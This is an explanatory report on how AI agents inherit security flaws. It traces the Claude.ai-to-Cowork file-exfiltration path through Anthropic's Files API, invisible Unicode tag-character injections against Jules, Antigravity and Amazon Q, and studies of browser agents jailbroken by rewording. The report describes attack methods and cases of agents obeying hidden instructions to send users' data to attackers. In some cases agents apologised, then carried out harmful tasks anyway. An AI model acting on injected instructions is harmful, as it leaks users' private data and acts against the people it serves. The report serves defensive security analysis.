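# Inherited security vulnerabilities in AI agent systems

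## What is an inherited vulnerability, and what turns a model into an agent?

An inherited vulnerability is a security weakness that a new product has because it reuses a model, code, a service or an assumption that already had it. Ordinary software has long had this problem, since one faulty library can weaken every program that includes it. AI companies have it too, because they usually build a product by taking an existing model, chat product or code editor and giving it more to do. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that when many developers adapt a large model to their own purposes, every adapted model inherits the original's flaws. By May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries had made the same point in official advice, writing in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption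 of agentic AI services* (2026) that "agents inherit LLM vulnerabilities" (LLM is short for large language model).

### From chat model to agent

A model is a trained neural network that turns text and other input into output. The interface connects the model to the world and includes input handling, output display, tools, permissions and network rules. In a plain chat product, the interface is simple. The user types, the model produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model in a software loop that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* that a stand-alone language model's only outside effect is text, while an agent can change its surroundings directly and may control data, computing power and money.

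Suppose a homeowner asks her assistant to find the plumber's latest invoice, compare it with the quote and put the due date in her calendar. The assistant follows a cycle that Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, a list of available tools and her request. It converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply contains either a final answer or a request for a tool, in this case a search of her mailbox. The software runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The model then requests the quote from her files and, in the next reply, a calendar entry. The loop ends when the model replies with a message to her instead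 of another tool request. A single request from a user can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the same cycle for its coding agent, Claude Code.

The errand needs several things that a bare chat window lacks. The mailbox search is a tool, a function that the software runs at the model's request. A connector links the agent to an outside service such as the mail provider, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Memory carries facts from one session to the next, so she doesn't have to explain again which account pays the household bills. Code execution lets the agent write and run a short program, say to add up a year of invoices. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines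 an agentic system by much the same parts. Such a system takes in its surroundings, plans over several steps, calls tools or runs code, and updates its memory from the results. The paper traces the insecurity of these systems to weak isolation between the parts, which lets a flaw in one spread to the others. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) treats each part as useful to attackers as well as users. For example, an attacker can plant a falsehood in an agent's memory, where it will be preserved along with what the agent has learned.

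All of this depends on delegated credentials. The mail provider accepts the assistant's requests because they carry the homeowner's login, and it cannot tell whether she wanted them. Vendors and employers often give an agent more access than the job needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Someone with few rights can then get the agent to do what he could not do directly, a pattern security engineers call the confused deputy.

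### The cause of prompt injection

Now suppose a stranger sends her an email containing, in white text on a white background, a request to send her bank correspondence to an outside address. If the agent complies, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a model reads instructions hidden in content such as a web page or document and follows them as if they came from the user. The harm here is exfiltration, which means sending private data to an attacker. The stranger didn't need access to the assistant, because he could put text where it would end up in the prompt.

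In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains the cause of prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command in a web form that expects data such as a name, and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the site's own command separate from the visitor's entry so that the database engine never interprets the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the vendor's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, and processes them all in the same way, by predicting the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

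Vendors wrap each part of the prompt in markers that name its role (system, user, tool output and so on) and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these markers work. They trained simple classifiers, or probes, on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. Then they applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Under the correct markers, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. When the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text, the same passages still scored 85%, because their wording had more influence than the marker.

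Real attacks also succeeded more often when the same measure was higher. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% when the probes found the least confusion about roles and 70% when they found the most. This is a correlation, but the probes detected the confusion before the model generated any tokens, so the agent's compliance cannot have caused it.

How often such attacks succeed depends a good deal on the attacker. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work, or the share of test scenarios in which an attack works within a set number of attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 post, reports a rate for its model Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark of roughly 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human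 testers came close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. These figures come from different models and tests, so they need not conflict. Ye and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that training has only taught models to recognise familiar attacks. If so, a low score is a poor predictor of how well a model resists unfamiliar ones.

### Sandboxes, allowlists and disclosure

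Training alone does not solve the problem, so vendors also restrict what a hijacked agent can reach. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks running code can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, which blocks changes to files outside the current working folder and sends internet traffic through a proxy, a relay that checks each destination. A sandbox's egress allowlist is the list of outside addresses it may contact. Even a short allowlist can be too permissive, because an approved address may offer functions that an attacker can use, as Anthropic learned with its desktop agent Claude Cowork. Sandboxes also have limits that users may not expect. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

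Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to those who can fix it, then publishes the details once it is fixed or an agreed time has passed. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one vulnerability, which defenders use to track and patch it.

### What counts as inherited

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability, in essence, as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it more broadly, as any weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. The broader definition suits agents better because a component that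 is safe by itself can be unsafe in the system where a vendor has put it.

A vulnerability in an agent system is inherited if an older component already had it. Other vulnerabilities are new. For example, large agent systems often pass work to sub-agents, and the main agent may treat their reports as more reliable than raw web pages because the reports come from inside the system. An attacker who can influence a sub-agent then has a route of attack that did not exist in plain chat products. Anthropic lists this among the risks it anticipates.

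Other flaws are of an old type but arise in new code. For example, a desktop agent might check that a file is inside an approved folder before working out where a shortcut in that folder leads, and then follow the shortcut to a file outside the folder. Programmers have made this mistake for decades, and a team can make it again without copying anyone's code.

Whether a flaw is inherited or new determines who needs to hear about it. The maker of a shared part is upstream, and the products that build on it are downstream. An inherited flaw in one downstream product may concern the upstream maker and all the other downstream products, while a flaw that a team introduced in its own product concerns only that team. For code, the CVE Program has a workable test. Products that are vulnerable because they share the vulnerable code share one identifier, and products with similar flaws in separate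 code should each have their own. The test does not cover a tendency that two products have because they run the same model, or a mistaken assumption that designers carried from one product to the next, though both are inherited in the ordinary sense.

Even within code, it can be unclear whether a vulnerability is inherited. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents wrote the same application with and without insecure applications alongside it. The insecure neighbours reduced the security of the new code by 3.4% on average, but made little difference when their kind of flaw could not apply to the task. When the researchers asked the agents to review their own work, the agents identified the flaw they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. Here the new code picked up an old pattern by imitation. It seems fair to call that inheritance when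 the influence is clear, but showing the influence takes a comparison like this one, which a maintainer with a single faulty file cannot make.

### Likelihood, damage and the four routes

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add exposure, which can reasonably count towards likelihood, since an agent that processes more text from strangers will meet more attacks. The blast radius is the most damage a hijacked or mistaken agent could do with the access it has. Likelihood and damage multiply, so if better training halves the chance of a hijack while new tools make the outcome ten times as bad, the expected loss is five times what it was. An inherited weakness can reach a new product through shared model behaviour, a shared code component or service, shared host software, or a shared assumption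 about who can be trusted or who is watching, and these routes do not all affect the same part of the risk.

Every product that runs on a given model starts with that model's tendency to follow misplaced instructions, whatever restraints the vendor then adds. This tendency affects how likely an attack is to succeed, but the damage depends on the new product's interface. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that text harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

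The effect of a flaw in shared code or services depends on what the shared part does. A flaw in code that processes incoming files makes a break-in more likely, especially once attackers can read about it. A flaw in code that enforces a sandbox or an allowlist increases the damage, because it removes a limit that the rest of the design relies on. Such flaws can persist for years after the original is fixed. In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of reusing open-source code. A program can call a separate library, known as a dependency, or developers can copy the whole source and develop it separately, which creates a fork. A fork made before the fix usually stays vulnerable until someone merges the fix into it.

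The researchers started from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities and traced the affected code history into 2.2 million forks. They then examined 195 suspected cases from popular projects by hand and judged 135 of them to be real, high-severity flaws that were still open; maintainers confirmed nine. About three in ten of the suspected cases were false alarms, so the 2.2 million forks are best treated as candidates for checking. The study covers open-source software in general, but it is relevant to agents because much of any agent is ordinary software.

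Host software is the existing program or operating system into which a vendor builds an agent, such as a code editor or browser. It mostly affects how much damage an exploit can do, because the agent commonly gets the host's access along with its unpatched flaws. Claude Code runs on the user's machine with access to files, the command line and the network, and Anthropic argues that a coding agent without such access would be of limited use. Host software can also make exploitation more likely, because a flaw that once required a person to open the wrong file may now be triggered by an agent that opens hundreds of files.

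Assumptions are the hardest of these to trace, because the old product and the new one may have no component in common. One such assumption is that files on a developer's own machine are safe, even though a project folder may contain settings that a stranger wrote. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks in which Claude Code ran code before the user had consented to anything. Such misplaced trust raises the likelihood of an attack because it lets an attacker's material in unchecked.

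The assumption that someone is watching affects both parts of the risk. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each consequential step, on the assumption that the user would weigh each request. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention the more they saw. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may well have been harmless. But a person who approves by habit will not stop a bad first step or the steps that follow it. The assumption may have been sound when a designer first made it for a product that did one small thing at a time. Under the CVE Program's rules, though, a change in circumstances can create a new vulnerability in an unchanged product, as growing computing power did with older encryption methods.

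## How did a reported flaw in Claude's chat product reappear in Claude Cowork?

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, can write short programs and run them in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. By October 2025 Anthropic had given those programs network access, mainly so that they could download ready-made code from package managers, where programmers publish it. The default setting allowed traffic only to package managers, which Anthropic presented as a balance between functionality and security. But the first entry on the setting's short egress allowlist, the list of destinations the programs could contact, was Anthropic's own API (application programming interface), which outside developers' software uses to reach Claude and related services.

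Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how an attacker could use that entry to steal a user's data. The services at that address include the Files API, which developers use to upload files to their Anthropic accounts for Claude to work on. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The sandbox did not restrict uploads to the user's own account. If a document contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key, Claude could run code that sent the user's data to the attacker's account, up to 30 MB per file and as many files as the attacker wanted.

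For his demonstration, Rehberger played a user who asks Claude to summarise a document from a stranger. Instructions hidden in the document had Claude use a new feature that searches past chats to find the user's latest conversation, then save it as a file and upload it. This worked the first time. Claude then refused for a good while, apparently because a key in plain text looked suspicious, until Rehberger made the instructions look more innocent. Claude's resistance therefore depended on the wording of the instructions, which an attacker controls.

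### An hour, then five days

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for software vendors. An hour later he learned that the report was out of scope because it concerned model safety, not security. He disagreed, arguing that the fault lay in the default network settings and that security protects users from adversaries, while safety protects them from accidents.

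The label mattered because a model safety problem calls for more training, while a security vulnerability in the network settings calls for changing those settings. On 30 October, Anthropic told Rehberger that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope after all and that closing the report had been a process error. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, he had already published by then.

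Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, including data from connected services, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. But users who had left the setting on "package managers only" could easily have thought the warning was for people with looser settings. Many users had never chosen a setting. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data*, network access at the time was on by default for individual Pro and Max accounts, and off for Team and Enterprise accounts until an administrator enabled it.

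Rehberger also suggested a remedy, which was to have the sandbox ensure that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's own account.

### The same path in a new product

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026, 79 days after Rehberger's report. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe it as a research preview for Max subscribers with Macs that extended Claude Code's abilities to non-programming work. The user connects a folder, and Claude reads, edits and creates files in it. Code that Claude writes runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the user's computer but has its own operating system.

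Two days later the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Its testers connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a Word file disguised as a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for Claude of the kind people share online. The file also contained instructions in text too small and pale for a person to notice. When the testers asked Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill, Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded the largest available file to the attacker's Anthropic account. The file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, and the attacker could then ask Claude about it.

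The model in that test was Claude Haiku, the smallest in Anthropic's range. In a second test, PromptArmor used Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model and one with a reputation for resisting injections. A user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Claude sent customer records out by the same path. The attack worked on both models, but without a count of failed attempts, we can't tell how much harder Opus was to fool.

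The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* notes that Anthropic had boasted of building Cowork in about a week and a half, with all the code written by Claude Code, and reasonably asks whether security got enough attention. But Anthropic had known about the path for eleven weeks, and outsiders can't tell whether a slower project would have led anyone to recheck the allowlist.

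### Why every check passed

Cowork had a good many safeguards between the hidden text and the attacker's account. The attack got past all of them.

| Safeguard | What it tested | Why the attack passed |
|---|---|---|
| Folder permission | Whether the user had connected the folder | The user had, for an ordinary task |
| The user's own reading | Whether the document looked harmless | The instructions were effectively invisible |
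| The model's training | Whether the text looked like an attack | Claude took it for part of the task |
| Human approval | Nothing, in this case | No step in the chain required it |
| Virtual machine | Whether code stayed inside its boundary | The folder was already inside |
| Egress proxy | Whether the destination was on the allowlist | Anthropic's own API was on it |
| API login | Whether the key was valid | The attacker's key was genuine |

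All of these safeguards except the model's training worked as designed. The virtual machine blocked access to the rest of the computer, the proxy let through an approved address, and the API accepted a paying customer's key. But the design didn't check whether the account receiving the data belonged to the data's owner. That check would have stopped the attack at the last step, even after Claude had obeyed the attacker.

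The attack would also have been hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned input has steered an agent into leaking data, the log contains only a successful, authorised API call. The isolation that contained Claude also kept the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers from inspecting the virtual machine.

### What Cowork inherited

PromptArmor attributes the attack to "known-but-unresolved isolation flaws in Claude's code execution environment" that now extended to Cowork. This is right about the attack path but slightly imprecise about the environment, because the two products had different ones. Claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's disk, while Cowork ran it in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The products shared a family of models that hidden text can mislead, a Files API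 that accepts uploads to any account, and an allowlist that included the API without restricting whose account the traffic could reach.

It is less clear how the allowlist entry got from one product to the other. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its custom allowlist proxy had failed while the established isolation software around it held, but did not say whether Claude.ai and Cowork used the same proxy code. Engineers may have reused a component, or a second team may have made the same natural assumption that traffic to the company's own servers needs no further check. Both would count as inheritance. To find further cases, someone would look for copies of the proxy if the code was reused, or for every product whose designers trusted the company's own address if the assumption was repeated.

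Rehberger demonstrated the October flaw in Claude.ai, as PromptArmor and The Decoder correctly report. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) and Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) wrongly place it in Claude Code. The mistake is understandable because Rehberger called the Claude.ai sandbox "Code Interpreter", SecurityWeek changed this to "Claude Code Interpreter", and Anthropic had announced that Cowork shared its foundations with Claude Code. Claude Code's sandbox, which blocks network access by default, has had other flaws.

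The error affects what can be learned from the case. The flaw had been reported in Claude's chat product, which a team adapting Claude Code had less reason to study. If it had come from Claude Code, the case would look like an ordinary example of a product inheriting bugs from the code it was built on, and a review of Claude Code before Cowork's launch might have caught it.

### From a filter of destinations to a grant of capability

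Anthropic explained in May that it had thought of the allowlist as a list of destinations Claude could safely contact. It now prefers to think of each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the sandbox access to every function available at that address. When the company approved its own API so that Cowork could query Claude, it also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

The entry could not be deleted because Cowork cannot work without the API, and a list of addresses can only allow or block each one entirely. Other addresses present the same difficulty. The package-manager setting in Claude.ai also covered GitHub, where people publish code as well as download it, and Rehberger thought it quite possible that other approved addresses would allow similar attacks, although he did not demonstrate one.

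The remedy was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. Anthropic gives each virtual machine a token, a temporary credential for that session, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it, so requests with an attacker's key are blocked. The proxy also blocks certain request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, which could have opened another way around the restrictions. Anthropic calls this a man-in-the-middle proxy, a term that usually describes an attack. The proxy has to decrypt each request to check its key, because web traffic is normally encrypted and a relay that checks only the destination cannot read the key.

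A server rule strict enough to block the attacker's uploads would also block ordinary customers, because the Files API is meant to let developers upload files to their own accounts with their own keys. When a hijacked Cowork session sends the attacker's key, the request is identical to one sent from the attacker's own laptop. Only the virtual machine has the information that the request started in someone else's session.

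The proxy runs in the same virtual machine as the code it is supposed to restrain, so code that gained full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it. The fix also covers only one route. A hijacked Claude could still damage the files in the folder, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that the network restrictions do not apply to Claude's web search, its tool for fetching web pages, or tools connected through MCP.

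The fix closely resembles what Rehberger had proposed in October. He wanted the sandbox to communicate only with the logged-in user's account, and a token that belongs to the user's session has much the same effect. It is hard to judge from outside how much work the fix took to build, but the idea was available before Cowork had any users.

### What the attacker could take

In Claude.ai, the attacker could take whatever Claude could bring into its sandbox: the user's past conversations, uploaded documents and data from connected services. The October flaw was therefore already serious, since people tell chatbots about their health and their employers' plans, and Anthropic's warning listed Google integrations among the sources at risk. Coverage of the January demonstration sometimes gives the impression that the chat flaw had been harmless until then.

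Cowork extended the risk to files on the user's own disk. In chat, a document was at risk if the user had uploaded it or linked the service that stored it. In Cowork, connecting a folder exposed everything in it, including files the user had forgotten were there. Anthropic encouraged people to use the product for jobs like tidying the desktop, where forgotten files tend to collect. PromptArmor took a file from the connected folder but did not break out into the rest of the computer.

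Cowork could also work with the user's browser and connected tools, and with the right connections it could send text messages or control other programs on a Mac. PromptArmor used none of these in its demonstration. They add to the risk mostly because each brings in more text that the user has not read, where someone could plant instructions. Gal Moyal of Noma Security told reporters that a hijacked Cowork could also delete data, or send emails and publish posts in the user's name. His warning is sound for prompt injection in general, but these actions don't depend on the Files API, and the new proxy would not prevent them.

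### Were the warnings enough?

Anthropic released Cowork to a limited group of paying subscribers and described it as "a research preview with unique risks due to its agentic nature and internet access". It told users about prompt injection, let them choose which folders Claude could see, and acknowledged that agent safety was still under development across the industry. It also advised them to keep sensitive files away from Claude and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". There is a reasonable case for releasing a product this way, since early users know they are taking a chance and outside researchers can test it before the wider public arrives. But the researchers found a flaw that Anthropic had already heard about, and none of the warnings that PromptArmor and Security Boulevard quote mentioned it.

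PromptArmor's objection came from Simon Willison, a programmer and writer on AI security, who thought it unfair to expect people who don't program to watch for such signs. The demonstration supports his view, and even expertise might not have helped much. The instructions were invisible in the document. A user who opened the details of the running command would have seen Claude sending one of the property files it was working with to Anthropic, which looks normal for a product made by Anthropic. The only odd element was an unfamiliar key, and few people would recognize their own keys by sight.

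Anthropic has since accepted much of this argument. In its May account, it explains that Cowork uses a virtual machine because a non-technical office worker shouldn't have to judge computer commands. On its current safety page, it tells users not to expect to check every command, but to look for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files or sites they never mentioned. This advice is more realistic, but it would not have exposed the January attack, because the file Claude opened was one it was supposed to analyse. Users also can't watch a scheduled task that runs while they are asleep.

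The advice to keep sensitive files out of reach is much better, because it protects a file such as a loan estimate even if the user notices nothing. But it conflicts with the product's purpose. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace said in Apostol's report that technically skilled people know how to isolate an agent or avoid a risky connector, while Cowork's intended users mostly do not.

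### When the fix shipped, and where

The date of the fix is hard to establish. On 16 January 2026, Apostol reported that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and change how it interacted with the API. By May, Anthropic was describing the new proxy as complete, but it did not say when the work was finished. The release notes have no entry for the fix, and InfoQ's July summary, *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, gives no date either.

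The only specific date for a fix comes from a personal blog. A March 2026 update to Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* dates a partial patch to mid-February. The blog cites no source for this, and it also dates Cowork's launch to January 2025, a year too early. Mid-February is plausible, but the better sources only support a date between mid-January and May. If the blog is wrong, the path may still have been open when Anthropic moved Cowork from preview to general release on 9 April, on Windows as well as Macs.

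It is not known whether Anthropic also applied the fix to code execution in Claude.ai, where Rehberger had found the flaw. Anthropic's account covers only Cowork's virtual machine, and neither its release notes nor the press coverage mentions a corresponding change to the chat product. PromptArmor's demonstration doesn't settle the question because the firm tested Cowork. Anthropic may or may not have quietly repaired Claude.ai before January.

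In September 2026 Anthropic began to merge chat and Cowork for individual subscribers, and since 6 October their new Cowork tasks have run on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the proxy for these cloud sessions is outside the sandbox, so code inside the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass it. This removes the weakness of a proxy that runs on the same machine as the code it restricts. The sandbox also holds only short-lived session tokens, which limits what an attacker could gain by stealing the user's credentials.

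But the attacker in this case supplied a key and never needed the user's credentials. The overview describes how the new proxy checks where requests go, but does not mention any check on whose key they carry. Anthropic may well have kept the token rule from the desktop version and left it out of a document meant for administrators. Anyone with two Anthropic accounts could find out by repeating Rehberger's test on their own data.

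## Which weaknesses come with the model itself?

Most companies that build on a model use it through its maker's API rather than running their own copy. Many products therefore share the same model, along with any behavior it learned in training. A product's developers can filter what goes in, check what comes out and limit the agent's tools, but they cannot remove the behavior from the model. Even the maker cannot fix it by correcting a line of code, because it comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together.

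### Text that only the model can read

Invisible text is a good example, because one researcher has followed it through several products for about two years. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, includes tag characters that match ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation one for one but normally don't appear on screen. A sentence written in them takes up no room on the page, but the model still receives it as tokens, like any other text. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* suggests that models can read such text because their training data happened to contain it. Cisco traces the technique to 11 January 2024, when the security researcher Riley Goodside posted it on Twitter.

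Johann Rehberger reported the problem of models following hidden instructions to Google on 22 February 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google accepted the report as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. The models of the time were less capable, but Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, frequently followed hidden instructions.

By then Google had built Jules, a coding agent that works on "issues", the requests and bug reports that programmers file on GitHub. Rehberger wrote an issue that asked for a one-line comment in a program. In invisible text, he also told the agent to add an extra function, then compile and run the result. Jules drew up a plan and, without anyone's approval, added the function and ran the code. A careful user could have spotted the function in the plan, but not in the issue. Rehberger reported this on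 26 May 2025. On 15 August he repeated the attack through a new feature that lets people assign an issue to Jules by adding a label, and Jules copied the hidden characters along with the rest of the text.

In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent. It inherited other flaws from the editor Google built it on, but its vulnerability to invisible text came from Gemini. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes Gemini 3 as exceptionally good at reading hidden instructions. In one demonstration the instructions were in a source file, and in another they were in a ticket that the agent fetched through MCP. Both times, the agent ran an attacker's commands on the developer's computer. Because Antigravity didn't filter out invisible text, the attacks needed no bug in its own code.

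When the security firm FireTail reported the behaviour in Gemini on 18 September 2025, Google declined to fix it and classed it as social engineering, according to BeyondMachines. Social engineering means deceiving a person rather than breaking software. This argument has some merit for a chat window, where the user usually has to paste the text in, and visible text can mislead a model too. It is less convincing for an assistant that reads calendar invitations and email, because the person makes no decision that an attacker could influence. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* points out the risk to such assistants. Google's answer is also hard to reconcile with its acceptance of the 2024 report.

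### Where a filter could go

The application is the easiest place to filter. Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with over a million downloads, runs on Anthropic's Claude models, which also read tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic did not intend to change this, so developers building on Claude had to filter the characters themselves. Rehberger reported the flaw to Amazon on 5 July 2025, and Amazon declared it resolved by 8 August. Sourcegraph also fixed the flaw in its coding agent Amp, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. An application's developers know which text came from strangers, so they can warn the user as well as strip the characters. But their filter protects only their own product, and every other developer has to find out about the problem separately.

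One company's products can differ in how well they detect hidden instructions. In February 2026 Rehberger hid instructions in a copy of OpenAI's published skill on security best practices, and an agent running on Claude followed them. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reports that when he retried on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused, but Claude.ai still did not do so for skills. He also scanned two public skill collections for hidden text and found nothing that looked malicious, so attackers apparently hadn't used this weakness there.

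A filter at the API would remove invisible tag characters from every request before the model reads it, which would protect all the maker's customers, even those who don't know about the problem. In August 2025 Rehberger knew of only one vendor, OpenAI, that had dealt with the problem at the model or API level. However, some customers, such as companies that build scanners for hidden text, may want the characters left in. Some invisible characters also have legitimate uses. The emoji for the Scottish flag contains six tag characters, and several Indian scripts need invisible joiners between letters. A filter can look for long runs instead of removing every invisible character. Rehberger's scanner gives serious warnings only for more than ten consecutive tag characters, so the flag doesn't trigger one.

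The third place is the model. Its tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, could discard the characters so that the network never receives them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) describes this as the most robust option. Unlike an API filter, it would protect people who run an open model on their own computers, as long as they keep the original tokenizer. The maker could instead train the model to ignore hidden text, but this only makes the model less likely to obey it.

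Filtering one set of invisible characters does not stop hidden instructions, though. Graves asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a different answer. He hid the instructions either in tag characters or in a binary code made of two zero-width characters. When he gave the models a tool for running code and a hint about the hidden text, GPT-5.2 followed 69–70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters and 48–68% of the zero-width ones. Graves thinks the tokenizers or training data explain the difference, but a filter like the one Rehberger credits to OpenAI might also explain it. An attacker can still switch to another encoding, and Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows that any two invisible characters can form one.

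Susceptibility to hidden text hardly mattered in a chatbot, but attackers could exploit it once the same model could run code. Without the code tool, no model complied more than 16.9% of the time across all the hidden-text conditions. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 0.8% to 49.2% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 16.9% to 71.2%, because the models could write a short program to decode the text.

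However, the high figures depend on the hints, which Graves put in the system prompt. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1% without a tool and 0–11% with one. An attacker who controls only a document cannot write the system prompt, but Rehberger found that a short visible cue in the document made the attack on Amazon Q more reliable. The rates without hints may therefore somewhat understate the risk.

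### Why a refusal is not a security boundary

By default, Antigravity let the model decide which commands were safe to run without asking the user. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse instructions in a file to download and run a stranger's script. Rehberger needed "a few tricks" to get around each model's refusals, and he concludes that refusals are "suggestions, and not a security boundary".

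A boundary, such as an operating system's block on a program's access to a file, holds however the request is worded. But a model's refusal is generated text, which training has only made likely in certain contexts. In an injection attack, the attacker writes part of the context and so can affect whether the model refuses. Anthropic likewise describes its own model-level defences as measures that "shape only what the agent tends to do".

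Such tendencies can differ even between models from the same maker and generation. Graves worded some of the hidden instructions as an order to ignore everything that came before, a phrase that appears often in models' training against attacks. This wording reduced Claude Opus 4's compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% but increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 43.7% to 59.6%.

A refusal also depends on the model detecting a problem with the request. In an authorised exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. It looked like ordinary setup work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, since the employee had submitted the prompt, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same. Network rules that blocked the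 outgoing request would have stopped the theft every time.

### From chat to browser

Models that refuse harmful requests in chat have not always refused them when acting as agents. For *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful requests in two versions, one for a chatbot and one for an agent operating a web browser. The chat version might ask for an email persuading someone to reveal a social security number, and the browser version would have the agent write that email to a particular person. The researchers built 40 imitation websites so that most of the tests could do no harm. A successful attack in these tests is a jailbreak, in which the user gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse.

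Without any tricks, OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% in the browser. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 complied least often in the browser, at 11% and 10%. When the researchers reworded the refused requests by hand, the totals rose to 98% for GPT-4o, 63% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 40% for Claude 3 Opus. Some agents apologised, refused several times in a row and then carried out the task anyway, so software could not rely on an apology as a sign that the agent had stopped.

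Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that refusal training used short conversations, while an agent's prompt is long and cluttered. The other is that the training probably included few browser tasks. They tested the first by putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens in front of the chat requests. Only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant, so length alone does not explain the gap. The second explanation fits better, though they did not test it directly. The browser version of each request also added practical details, and GPT-4o made some mistakes in judging the results, but neither seems likely to produce a difference of 62 percentage points.

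*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) collects similar findings. In one, a web agent complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks, although its model had refused all of them in chat.

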